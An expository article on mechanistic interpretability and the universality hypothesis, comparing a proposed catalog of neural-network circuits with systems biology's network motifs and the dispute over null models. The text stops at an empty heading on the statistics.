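# A Reusable Catalog of Circuits Shared Across Neural Networks

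## Circuits, features and the universality hypothesis

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers look for the parts of a network that do a particular job, then test their account by changing those parts and watching the output. The work is slow, and researchers usually have to start again with each new model. According to the universality hypothesis, separately trained networks form much the same internal mechanisms. If that is right, researchers could describe each mechanism once in a catalog and look for it in every later model. In 2002, systems biologists made a similar proposal about the wiring of living cells, under the name of network motifs.

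### A network as a graph

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that can be drawn as a graph. Each node computes a number, or a list of numbers, from its inputs. Each edge multiplies a number by a weight and passes it on. The smallest node is a neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs improve. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, the people who build a network do not automatically know what its parts do.

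Most current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool for non-experts, reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer of the model revises that vector in turn. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

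The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. After ℓ layers the stream therefore holds a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

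Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, and Attn and MLP are the outputs of the attention and MLP components in each layer. Because these terms are added together, a researcher can isolate one component's contribution and then remove or replace it.

Attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one, then copies information from the heavily weighted positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks contain the transformer's neurons and transform the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

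### From neurons to features

Labeling every neuron with the thing it responds to often fails to make sense of such a graph, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Researchers have therefore moved to a different unit, the feature. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. Projecting an activation vector onto the direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Pushing the activations along the direction shows whether the feature has any effect. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call something a feature only if its activity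 predicts a concept and it has a causal effect on behaviour connected with that concept.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly so. Features can therefore share neurons with some interference, which stays low as long as overlapping features rarely occur together. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

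A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling such overlapping features apart. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Training in the standard version minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original activation vector, z lists the strengths of the features, D(z) is the attempt to rebuild h from them, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once.

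Features can also serve as the nodes of a graph. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP blocks with an approximation made of sparse features and calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The resulting attribution graph is a directed graph of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Each edge equals the source feature's activity times the weight between the two features, so the edges arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically cut the number of nodes tenfold while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%.

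A companion study by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph had a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the model itself and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to Sacramento. They got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The original method also took the attention patterns as given. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to explain them in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

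### How researchers find and test a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network's computation that is causally responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers draw it as a subgraph whose nodes may be features or whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks). Some circuits account for behaviour on a single prompt, and others for behaviour on a task, which in practice means a dataset of prompts that all require the same skill.

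Two standard experiments test whether part of a network is causally responsible for a behaviour. Ablation switches off the part to see how the behaviour changes. Zero ablation sets the part's activations to zero, while mean ablation sets them to their average over some set of inputs, which removes only what varies from input to input. Activation patching is more selective and replaces the part's activations with those it produced on a different prompt.

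Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with an invented circuit. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" in response to the combination. No other part of the model affects this completion. A researcher who didn't know the circuit could use activation patching to look for it.

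1. Run the model on "Nobel Peace" (the clean prompt) and save all the activations.
2. Run it on two random words (the corrupted prompt) and save those activations too.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one part with its corrupted activation. If the score of "Prize" collapses, that part was necessary.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one part with its clean activation. If "Prize" comes back, that part was sufficient.
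5. Repeat for every part of interest.

Overwriting clean activations with corrupted ones identifies the head, the neuron and the starting vectors of both words. Overwriting corrupted activations with clean ones identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone does not help, because the neuron also depends on "Peace", which is missing from the corrupted prompt. Using only this second kind of patching would therefore miss most of the circuit.

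The reverse problem arises when two parts can each do the job alone. Breaking either one then changes nothing, so both look unimportant. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that patching one site at a time, however carefully it is done, cannot detect some kinds of interaction between sites.

Real circuits are bigger. In the best-known early example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small supplies the last name in a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave the right name (here Mary) a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Working backwards from the output, they found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Three of the groups explain most of this behavior. One detects that John has occurred twice, another steers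 attention away from the repeated name, and a third copies the remaining name to the output.

The researchers mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and tested whether the circuit could still do the task. They also checked whether it left out heads that the model uses or included heads that the model does not need. The circuit did well overall but failed the hardest of these tests. One reason was a group of backup heads, which normally contribute little but take over the copying when the heads that usually do it are ablated. Such gaps are normal, and according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

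### The three claims of *Zoom In*

The circuits programme took shape in *Zoom In*, an essay that Chris Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2020 after long study of InceptionV1. Its first claim is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

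Their main example for the first two claims is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges in one orientation. Its weights can be interpreted. A later curve detector has positive weights from earlier detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. Using only this understanding, the researchers set a curve detector's weights by hand, and the copy behaved much like the original.

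Olah and colleagues called all three claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong.

They offered the least evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image models (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). High-low frequency detectors respond where fine detail on one side meets smoothness on the other. The researchers described this evidence as "anecdotal" and said that a correlation between neurons in two models would not be enough, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector will tend to respond to the same pictures. Better evidence would require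 characterising several features, showing that the same features form in many models, and then showing that the same weights connect them.

The essay also borrows the idea of a circuit motif from systems biology, where a motif is a pattern that recurs in complex graphs such as gene regulation networks. Understanding one motif helps researchers understand every graph that contains it. The motifs that Olah and colleagues named are rather abstract. In "unioning over cases", for example, a network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways and then merges the two. They thought studying motifs might eventually matter more than studying individual circuits, but they wanted a stock of well-understood circuits first. A year later, Elhage and colleagues applied the same idea to language models, hoping to find motifs in very small transformers that would also apply to larger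 ones.

Researchers disagree about how much depends on universality. Olah and colleagues wrote that if it held in the strongest sense, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers catalogue across models. If it were mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year, which they considered a setback but not a fatal one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) instead treats universality as a basic premise of the whole field, because without it every network could have its own procedure for every task.

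The hypothesis also has a weak and a strong version. Barez and colleagues define weak universality as models converging on the same algorithms, possibly encoded in different ways. Strong universality means that the internal representations converge as well. If the strong version holds, detailed findings about one model should transfer fairly readily to the next, whereas under the weak version they may apply only to a family of models or to a task.

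### What a catalog would contain

A catalog entry lists a circuit's wiring, its function, a test for recognizing it, and the models in which researchers have confirmed it. For example, an entry could describe the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer transformers without MLP blocks.

In the sequence A B C A B, the natural continuation is C. The wiring consists of two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C carries information about B. The later one, the induction head, uses that information to attend from the second B to the position of C, and raises the score of the token there. The function is to continue a sequence that has occurred before. A recognition test could give a model repeated sequences and check that the later head attends to the token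 after the earlier occurrence, and that ablating either head makes the prediction worse.

The list of models confirmed to have induction heads would begin with the two-layer transformers. It would need notes, because the mechanism is more complicated in larger models, according to Barez and colleagues. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found induction heads in the circuit that handles the Mary and John example, where they help signal that a name has occurred twice.

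*Zoom In* imagines a catalog without arguing for one step by step. Laid out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Patterns recur. Networks that different people train, on different data or from different random starting weights, contain the same features and circuits.
2. They recur more often than chance explains. A large network has so many parts that some resemblances will turn up between any two, so the count needs a baseline for comparison.
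3. The pattern tells an observer what the network computes. Otherwise an entry would record a shape, and someone would still have to work out what it does in each model.
4. Entries are stable and distinct. Different examples of one task lead to the same circuit, and different tasks lead to different circuits.
5. Entries carry over. What researchers have confirmed in some models also holds in a model that nobody has examined yet.
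6. Therefore an auditor, who examines a model for hidden or harmful behaviour, can look its mechanisms up instead of rediscovering them.

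## What a network motif is and what biologists first claimed for it

Eighteen years before *Zoom In*, biologists applied the first three steps of this argument to living cells. They counted small wiring patterns in a cell's control network, compared the counts with those expected by chance, and treated the unusually common patterns as working parts. They started with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

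### A cell's genes as a graph

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually holds the instructions for one protein. To make the protein, a cell first copies the gene into RNA, a step called transcription. A cell does not make all its proteins all the time. Proteins called transcription factors attach to the DNA beside a gene and raise or lower the rate of copying. The cell makes transcription factors from genes too, so some genes control others.

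These relations form a directed graph. Each node is a gene, and an edge from X to Y means that gene X encodes a transcription factor that regulates gene Y. Some edges represent activation and others repression, but the basic motif count includes both without distinguishing them. In bacteria, neighbouring genes often share a single RNA copy. Such a group is called an operon and counts as one node.

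Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, assembled the bacterium's network from an existing database and a literature search. The network has 116 transcription factors, 424 operons and 577 interactions. In 58 of these interactions, a transcription factor regulates its own operon. The other 519 are edges between different nodes.

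One small part of the network controls the use of arabinose, a sugar. The transcription factor Crp regulates the gene for a second transcription factor, AraC, and both regulate the araBAD operon. This is a feed-forward loop, a three-node pattern in which X acts on Z both directly and through Y.

### How the method finds a motif

Six months later, *Network Motifs* (Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, 2002) extended the method to any directed graph. It defined network motifs as patterns that occur significantly more often in a network than in randomized versions of it. The paper and its *Supplementary Web material* give the procedure.

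1. Count every pattern of three or four connected nodes. Three nodes can be connected by directed edges in 13 different ways, and four nodes in 199.
2. Rewire the network. Pick two edges at random, X1 → Y1 and X2 → Y2, and swap their targets to get X1 → Y2 and X2 → Y1. Skip the swap if either new edge already exists. After many swaps the wiring is random, but every node has as many incoming and outgoing edges as before. Pairs of nodes that act on each other swap only with other such pairs, so their number stays the same too.
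3. When testing four-node patterns, go on swapping until the randomized network also contains each of the 13 three-node patterns exactly as often as the real one.
4. Produce 1,000 randomized networks in this way and count the patterns in each.
5. Compute the Z-score, which is the real count minus the mean randomized count, divided by the standard deviation of the randomized counts:

Z = (N_real − mean(N_rand)) / SD(N_rand)

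6. Apply the cutoff. A pattern is a motif if the probability that a randomized network contains it at least as often as the real one is below 1%. It must also occur at least four times with completely separate sets of nodes, and exceed the randomized mean by more than 10%.

The second step matters because a few transcription factors have very many targets, and these hubs create patterns even when the wiring is otherwise random. If 519 edges were placed at random among 424 nodes with no other constraint, we would expect about two feed-forward loops. (There are 424 × 423 × 422 ways to assign nodes to X, Y and Z, and each of the three edges is present with probability 519/(424 × 423).) If each node must also keep its original number of edges, the average rises to seven.

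The third step serves a similar purpose. A four-node pattern that contains a feed-forward loop will tend to be common wherever feed-forward loops are common, and it should not count as a separate discovery. Ordinary swapping changes the three-node counts, so the program measures how far they have drifted:

E = Σ_k |V_real,k − V_rand,k| / (V_real,k + V_rand,k)

Here V is the count of three-node pattern k in the real or the randomized network. The program accepts any swap that lowers E. It also accepts swaps that raise E, each with probability exp(−ΔE/T), so that the search does not get stuck. It slowly lowers T until E reaches zero.

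### The counts in *E. coli*

The real network contains 40 feed-forward loops. The randomized networks contain 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. These figures give Z = (40 − 7)/3 = 11, but the published value is 10 because the printed figures are rounded. No other three-node pattern passed the cutoff.

Among the four-node patterns, only the bi-fan passed. In a bi-fan, X and Y each act on the same two targets, Z and W. *E. coli* has 203 of them, against 47 ± 12 in the randomized networks, for a Z-score of 13. Shen-Orr and colleagues had compared the same 203 with a mean of 57 ± 14, because their randomization kept each node's number of edges but not the three-node counts. The bi-fan is overrepresented against both baselines, but the baseline depends on what the randomization holds fixed. *Comment on "Network Motifs"* (2004) opened a longer dispute over that choice.

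The 40 feed-forward loops overlap a good deal. Shen-Orr and colleagues report that they belong to 22 different systems and that only 10 transcription factors take the position of X. The researchers also sorted the loops by sign. In a coherent loop, the direct effect of X on Z has the same sign as the indirect effect through Y, whereas in an incoherent loop the signs are opposite. Coherent loops account for most of the excess, with 34 found against 4.4 ± 3 expected, compared with 6 incoherent loops against 2.5 ± 2 expected.

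### Yeast, worms, food webs and chips

Milo and colleagues then ran the method on networks that have nothing physical in common. Some of their results were:

| Network | Pattern | Real count | Randomized count | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | Feed-forward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Yeast genes | Feed-forward loop | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Yeast genes | Bi-fan | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 | 41 |
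| *C. elegans* neurons | Feed-forward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | Bi-fan | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |
| Little Rock Lake food web | Three-chain | 3,219 | 3,120 ± 50 | 2.1 |
| Little Rock Lake food web | Bi-parallel | 7,295 | 2,220 ± 210 | 25 |
| Forward-logic chip s15850 | Feed-forward loop | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |
| Digital multiplier s838 | Three-node feedback loop | 40 | 1 ± 1 | 38 |

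Biologists have mapped the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. An edge in that network is a connection between two neurons. In the food webs, edges run from predator to prey. A three-chain is X → Y → Z. In a bi-parallel pattern, X acts on both Y and Z, which both act on W. In the three-node feedback loop, X acts on Y, Y on Z, and Z on X.

The strength of the evidence varies widely. *E. coli* has almost six times as many feed-forward loops as its randomized versions, while the worm has only 1.4 times as many. By the printed figures, three-chains are only about 3% more common in Little Rock Lake than in its randomized versions, which fails the 10% rule. Milo and colleagues still counted the lake as one of the five food webs, out of seven, with this motif. The evidence for the bi-parallel pattern is much stronger, since it was overrepresented in all seven webs and was more than three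 times as common in Little Rock Lake as in the randomized networks.

Z-scores also tend to grow with the size of the network, so they are a poor guide to how much a pattern matters. In a network of hyperlinks between 325,729 web pages, one pattern had a Z-score of 15,000. To see why, Milo and colleagues cut the *E. coli* network into pieces of different sizes. Feed-forward loops made up about the same share of three-node patterns in small pieces as in large ones, but in randomized pieces their share fell sharply as the pieces grew. The gap between real and randomized networks therefore widens with size even if the real wiring stays much the same. They suggested that this steady share in the real network might be a common property of evolved and designed systems.

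### Building blocks, selection and universal classes

The paper's title calls motifs "simple building blocks of complex networks". Uri Alon, who led the group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, took the idea from engineering. In a 2004 news item from Rockefeller University Press, he said he wanted to "break the network down into elementary circuits and building blocks".

Shen-Orr and colleagues had already tried this for *E. coli*, redrawing the network with symbols for three structures. The first was the feed-forward loop. The second was the single-input module, in which one transcription factor alone controls a set of operons, as ArgR controls five operons for making the amino acid arginine. The third was a dense region in which many transcription factors jointly control many operons. They found six such regions, and more than 70% of all operons were connected to them. The resulting map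 is far easier to read than a drawing with 519 lines. However, the clustering rule partly determines where each dense region ends, and the researchers noted that other rules would give slightly different groupings.

A bolder claim was that motifs are common because they are useful. The Weizmann Institute's *Networking Naturally* presents Alon as starting from the idea that patterns with an important function might recur more often than expected by chance. Milo and colleagues found some support for this in gene systems from a bacterium and yeast, which both contained feed-forward loops and bi-fans. The two systems do different jobs and did not descend from a common ancestral system, so copying from one ancestor would not easily explain the shared patterns. Milo and colleagues also studied food webs, where a feed-forward loop is a predator that eats both another animal and that animal's prey.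 These loops were less common than in randomized webs, so the researchers suggested that selection works against them.

A count cannot show this directly, though, because usefulness is only one possible reason a pattern is common. The way a network grows could also favour some patterns. Milo and colleagues mostly wrote that motifs "may" have functions or reflect the constraints under which a network evolved. Later work has often been less careful. *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks* (2025) asserts that natural selection has actively shaped the connections in the *E. coli* network, then introduces motifs as a way to find the meaningful ones.

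The broadest claim was that "motifs may thus define universal classes of networks." Gene networks, worm neurons and forward-logic chips all process information, and all three had feed-forward loops and bi-fans as motifs. Food webs carry energy, and none of the motifs common to food webs appeared in the gene networks, though one of them, the bi-parallel pattern, appeared in the worm's neurons.

Electronic chips are the best test of this claim, because engineers know what each chip is for. The five forward-logic chips shared one set of motifs and three digital fractional multipliers shared another, so the motifs sorted the chips by function. But the sample was small, and the multipliers may not be independent cases. They have 10, 20 and 40 three-node feedback loops, and the number of nodes also roughly doubles from one to the next. They look like one design built at three sizes, which would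 make their shared motifs weak evidence that separate designers, or separate evolutionary histories, would produce the same wiring.

The maps of these networks were also incomplete. Milo and colleagues reported that adding, removing or rearranging 20% of the edges at random left every network's set of motifs unchanged. But real gaps may not be random, because biologists study some genes far more than others. The yeast network of 2002 had 1,052 edges. Monteiro, Pedreira and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing regulatory features of the current transcriptional network of Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, reported that a database of yeast regulation listed 195,470 associations by 2020. Only 11,486 of those had evidence both that the transcription factor attaches beside the gene and that it changes the gene's activity. Monteiro and colleagues found that the degree to which motifs stand out changes as the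 map becomes more complete.

The central result for gene networks has held up better. *Generation of Realistic Gene Regulatory Networks by Enriching for Feed-Forward Loops* (2022) examined networks from *E. coli*, yeast, mice and humans, and found that the feed-forward loop was still the only three-node pattern that occurred more often than expected.

### Superfamilies of networks

Because Z-scores grow with size, researchers could not use them directly to compare a cell with the World Wide Web. Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Superfamilies of evolved and designed networks*, dealt with this by looking at all 13 three-node patterns together and rescaling their Z-scores:

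SP_i = Z_i / (Σ_j Z_j²)^(1/2)

The result is the network's significance profile, a list of 13 numbers whose squares add up to one. Suppose there were only two patterns, with Z-scores of 3 and 4 in a small network and 30 and 40 in a large one. Both networks would have the profile (0.6, 0.8). The profile keeps the relative prominence of each pattern and discards the overall scale. Patterns that are rarer than expected by chance have negative values.

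The researchers grouped networks with similar profiles into superfamilies. The gene networks of yeast and the bacteria *E. coli* and *Bacillus subtilis* had almost identical profiles, with correlations above 0.99. In all three, feed-forward loops were common and three-chains were rare. Milo and colleagues attributed the shortage of chains to the need for speed. A microbe has to respond to stress or new food within minutes, but each extra step in a chain of genes often takes tens of minutes because a protein has to build up before it can act on the next gene.

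Another superfamily contained the networks of the worm's neurons, of signalling proteins in mammalian cells, and of the genes that guide development in fruit flies and sea urchins. In these systems, each step is fast compared with the response the organism needs. For example, a worm typically has to react within a second, and its neurons respond in under a tenth of a second. The researchers proposed that this difference in timing separates the two superfamilies.

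In 2002, the networks of worm neurons and microbial genes had seemed alike because they shared two motifs, but their full profiles put them in different superfamilies. The neuron data had also changed, since the earlier study used only pairs of neurons joined by at least five synapses and the later one used all connections. The new groups depended on the size of the pattern, and networks in the same superfamily sometimes had quite different four-node profiles.

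The very high correlations also reflect fewer independent facts than they appear to, because the 13 numbers in each profile constrain one another. When the randomization keeps each node's number of edges fixed, a network with more triangles than expected has fewer open, V-shaped patterns than expected. Such trade-offs leave the 13 numbers with only seven degrees of freedom.

The remaining superfamilies came from outside biology. Networks of links between web pages had profiles close to those of friendships in small social groups, where two people liked by the same person often like each other. Networks of adjacent words in English, French, Spanish and Japanese formed a separate group with few triangles. Milo and colleagues attributed this to grammar, because words of one type tend to precede words of another, as prepositions precede nouns and articles. They built an artificial network with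 two groups of nodes and random edges only between the groups, and its profile resembled those of the four languages.

That last result weakens the link between a network's profile and its purpose, because a simple rule about which nodes may connect produced the pattern without selection for any task. In the same paper, the researchers also used models that only connect nearby points to match the profiles of undirected four-node patterns in a power grid and several protein structures.

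Milo and colleagues gave two possible explanations for the superfamilies. The networks might have developed similar local wiring by accident, through different histories, or they might have similar circuits because they evolved to do similar tasks. They found the second possibility more intriguing, because findings about one network could then help explain another in the same superfamily, but they did not test it. Two years later, *The immune-body cytokine network defines a social architecture of cell interactions* (2006) called shared tasks the probable explanation. The network it studied, made up of signals between immune cells, had a profile most like those of social groups and the Web.

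### A short list, and what it leaves out

Part of the method's appeal was that it seemed to simplify so much. A biologist studying *E. coli* had to understand only one of the 13 possible three-node patterns and one of the 199 four-node patterns. The reduction is somewhat smaller than those numbers suggest, because *An approach to evaluate the topological significance of motifs and other patterns* (2009) found that only four of the 13 three-node patterns occur in *E. coli* at all. Still, a laboratory could study two patterns in detail, and the same procedure worked on any graph. Milo and colleagues' 2002 paper has since gathered more than 6,000 citations in the Scopus database.

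Biologists routinely guess what an unfamiliar gene does by finding a known gene with a similar sequence. Shen-Orr and colleagues hoped that similar wiring could offer the same kind of clue about a newly discovered gene circuit. A catalog of neural network circuits would serve nearly the same purpose, and it depends on the same assumption that patterns that look alike do the same thing.

A list built on frequency can also omit important patterns. Milo and colleagues acknowledged in 2002 that "patterns that are functionally important but not statistically significant could exist" and that their method would miss them. Their own *E. coli* data contain a likely example. The six incoherent feed-forward loops, counted separately, had a P value of about 0.03, above the 1% cutoff. They entered the list only because the count ignored signs and grouped them with the 34 coherent loops. Yet the incoherent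 loop has a distinctive behaviour. It can turn a steady input into a brief pulse of output, as *Network hypermotifs in biological systems* (2026) describes.

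## More common than chance: the dispute over null models

When a motif appeared more often in a real network than in the randomized ones, many researchers took this as a sign that natural selection had favoured the pattern for its function. That conclusion follows only if the randomized networks include everything that shapes a real network except selection. Otherwise, a pattern can be more common in the real network for reasons unrelated to its function. The second premise of the catalog argument, that patterns recur more often than chance explains, depends on the same kind of comparison.

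### Motifs without selection

In August 2004, in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, Yael Artzy-Randrup and three colleagues at Tel Aviv University challenged the inference. Their main example was the nervous system of *C. elegans*, where neighbouring neurons are more likely to connect than distant ones. After thousands of edge swaps, the chance that two neurons connect no longer depends on the distance between them. Yet closeness produces triangles by itself, because if X is near Y and Y is near Z, then X is probably fairly near Z too, which makes a third edge likely.

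To see how much this could matter, the researchers built a toy network of 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid. They drew edges at random, with a probability that fell with distance along a bell curve, and no rule favoured any pattern. They then ran the standard test against 2,000 randomized versions. The feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel pattern, the motifs that Milo and colleagues had reported in the worm, all had Z-scores above 2. The toy network also roughly reproduced the worm's profile across all the three-node patterns. This somewhat surprised the researchers, who had not tried to model the worm realistically.

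Their other toy networks grew by preferential attachment, in which each new node tends to connect to nodes that already have many edges. They tried two versions that differed only in the direction of the edges. When every edge ran from an older node to a newer one, feed-forward loops were always significantly more common than in the randomized networks. When the researchers chose the directions at random, feed-forward loops were significantly rarer. Neither network had undergone selection, yet the usual interpretation would be that evolution had favoured the loop in the first and opposed it in the second. Part of the reason for the difference is that no cycle can form when all edges run from old to new, so every triangle is a feed-forward loop. Swapping edges loses the age order and turns some triangles into feedback loops.

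Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also objected to comparing very different networks against the same baseline. A null model with spatial clustering might suit neurons but not genes. If researchers apply the same unsuitable randomization to both, the two networks may look alike only because of what the randomization leaves out. In the case of food webs, ecologists already knew that animals do not eat one another at random, so rejecting that possibility teaches them very little.

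The toy networks prove that exceeding the usual baseline is not enough to show that a motif was selected for. They are much weaker evidence about where the worm's motifs come from, although Artzy-Randrup and colleagues thought local clustering was the more likely source. Z-scores depend on network size, so a score above 2 in a grid of 900 nodes is only loosely comparable to scores from a nervous system of about 300 neurons.

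### The missing feedback loops

Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Response to comment on "network motifs"*, replied in the same issue of *Science*. Two of them took the geometry further. Itzkovitz and Alon, in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, calculated which patterns distance alone would produce. In their model, N nodes sit on a lattice with d dimensions, and the chance of an edge depends only on distance. A pattern with n nodes and g edges then occurs in numbers proportional to

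N · R^((n − g − 1)d) · k^g

where R is the typical reach of an edge and k is the average number of edges per node. In a fully random network of the same size, the number is proportional to N^(n − g) · k^g. A triangle has three nodes and three edges, so the number of triangles grows in step with N in the geometric network but stays constant in the random one. In a large enough network, every pattern with at least as many edges as nodes will therefore pass as a motif because of geometry alone.

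This means much of the objection is right, but it also provides a test. If distance alone shaped networks, all of these patterns would be motifs, but most real networks have only some of them. Feedback loops are especially useful for this test. Each of a triangle's three edges can point either way, which gives eight arrangements, of which six are feed-forward loops and two are feedback loops. A network shaped only by distance should therefore have three feed-forward loops for every feedback loop, regardless of the number of dimensions or how quickly the chance of an edge falls with distance. The worm's full network has about 22 feed-forward loops for every feedback loop. Its network of strong connections, with at least five synapses each, has no feedback loops.

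Reigl, Alon and Chklovskii reasoned the same way in *Search for computational modules in the C. elegans brain*. They accepted that closeness might partly explain the feed-forward loops, but pointed out that it should make feedback loops common as well. They also considered whether the feed-forward loops simply reflect signals flowing from sensory neurons through interneurons to motor neurons. This explanation did not fit either, because feed-forward loops were over-represented among interneurons alone, and about 40% of all the feed-forward loops either had all three neurons in the same group or included a connection that ran backwards.

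Reigl and colleagues left open the possibility that closeness and forward flow together are enough. Itzkovitz and Alon tested a very similar idea by giving the edges in their model a preferred direction. With the strongest possible bias, the model matched the worm's full network on several measures. One was the ratio between the counts of two four-node patterns whose nodes have the same numbers of incoming and outgoing edges, so hubs cannot distort the result. This ratio was 0.84 in the worm, 0.8 in the biased model, and 2 in the unbiased one. But the biased model could not explain why so many pairs of neurons connect in both directions, and it failed for the strong connections, where the ratio was 0.08.

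Distance alone therefore does not account for the worm's motifs, although a model with both distance and direction accounts for a fair amount of the full map. Itzkovitz and Alon ruled out two geometric models and concluded that the strong connections also reflect biological function, but other models without selection might do better. The 3-to-1 test also has a weakness, which Itzkovitz and Alon acknowledged in a note: the ratio changes when the comparison networks keep each node's real number of edges.

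### What a null model must hold fixed

The dispute suggests that a null model should hold fixed every feature that could change the count for reasons other than the one being tested, and randomize the rest. For a claim about selection on wiring, those features include the number of edges at each node, the distances between nodes, any overall direction of flow and the way the network grew.

Nobody can be sure that a list of properties to hold fixed in a null model is complete. Holding more and more of them fixed does not solve this problem, because a randomization that preserved the exact number of feed-forward loops could never reveal an excess of them. Researchers have to decide what they are asking before they choose what to shuffle, and different choices can lead to very different lists of motifs.

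Metabolic networks are one example, with chemical compounds in a cell as nodes and an edge wherever one compound influences the amount of another. Prill and colleagues had reported that the over-represented motifs in several other kinds of biological network tend to be dynamically stable, meaning that they settle back after a disturbance. Their null model placed edges at random without preserving the number of edges at each node. In *Stability from Structure*, van Nes, Bellomo and colleagues (2008) applied the method to yeast metabolism and then replaced this null model with edge swapping, which changed the results significantly. They did not find that stable motifs were enriched in metabolic networks. They also noted that purely random placement almost never makes two nodes act on each other, so a pattern that contains such a pair may be absent from every random network. The standard deviation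 is then zero and the Z-score infinite.

Adding biological information to a null model can matter as much as preserving edge counts. *Generating confidence intervals on biological networks* reports that the Z-score of the fully connected four-node pattern fell by half when the randomization took account of each node's annotations.

A recent study of the worm shows how far the choice can go. Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026), in *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, labelled each of 3,638 connections as excitatory, inhibitory or unknown, which gives 710 possible three-node patterns. They left the wiring alone and randomized only the labels, in two ways:

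| What the researchers shuffled | Over-represented patterns | Under-represented patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical signals that neurons release, from which they worked out new labels | 38 | 9 |
| The labels themselves | 147 | 148 |

When they also counted copies embedded in denser patterns, two patterns were over-represented against one null model and under-represented against the other.

Whether a connection excites or inhibits depends on the chemical the sending neuron releases and on the receiving neuron's receptors. Shuffling the labels directly ignores this, so it can give a neuron inhibitory inputs for which it has no receptors. Many of the 295 patterns that stood out against this baseline probably reflect those chemical constraints rather than anything about the patterns themselves.

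The more realistic shuffle also has a flaw. It produced many mismatches between chemicals and receptors, so the randomized networks had more unknown connections than the real worm and fewer excitatory ones. Patterns without unknown connections are therefore rarer in this baseline and more likely to count as over-represented in the worm, and 23 of the 38 over-represented patterns had no unknown connections. Reassuringly, all but one of the patterns that stood out against this baseline also stood out against the other, which keeps the number of each label fixed. Szilagyi and colleagues were still cautious about the feed-forward loop with three excitatory connections. Although it was over-represented, its count fell significantly when they randomly changed 10% of the labels to imitate errors in the data.

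### Problems with the statistics

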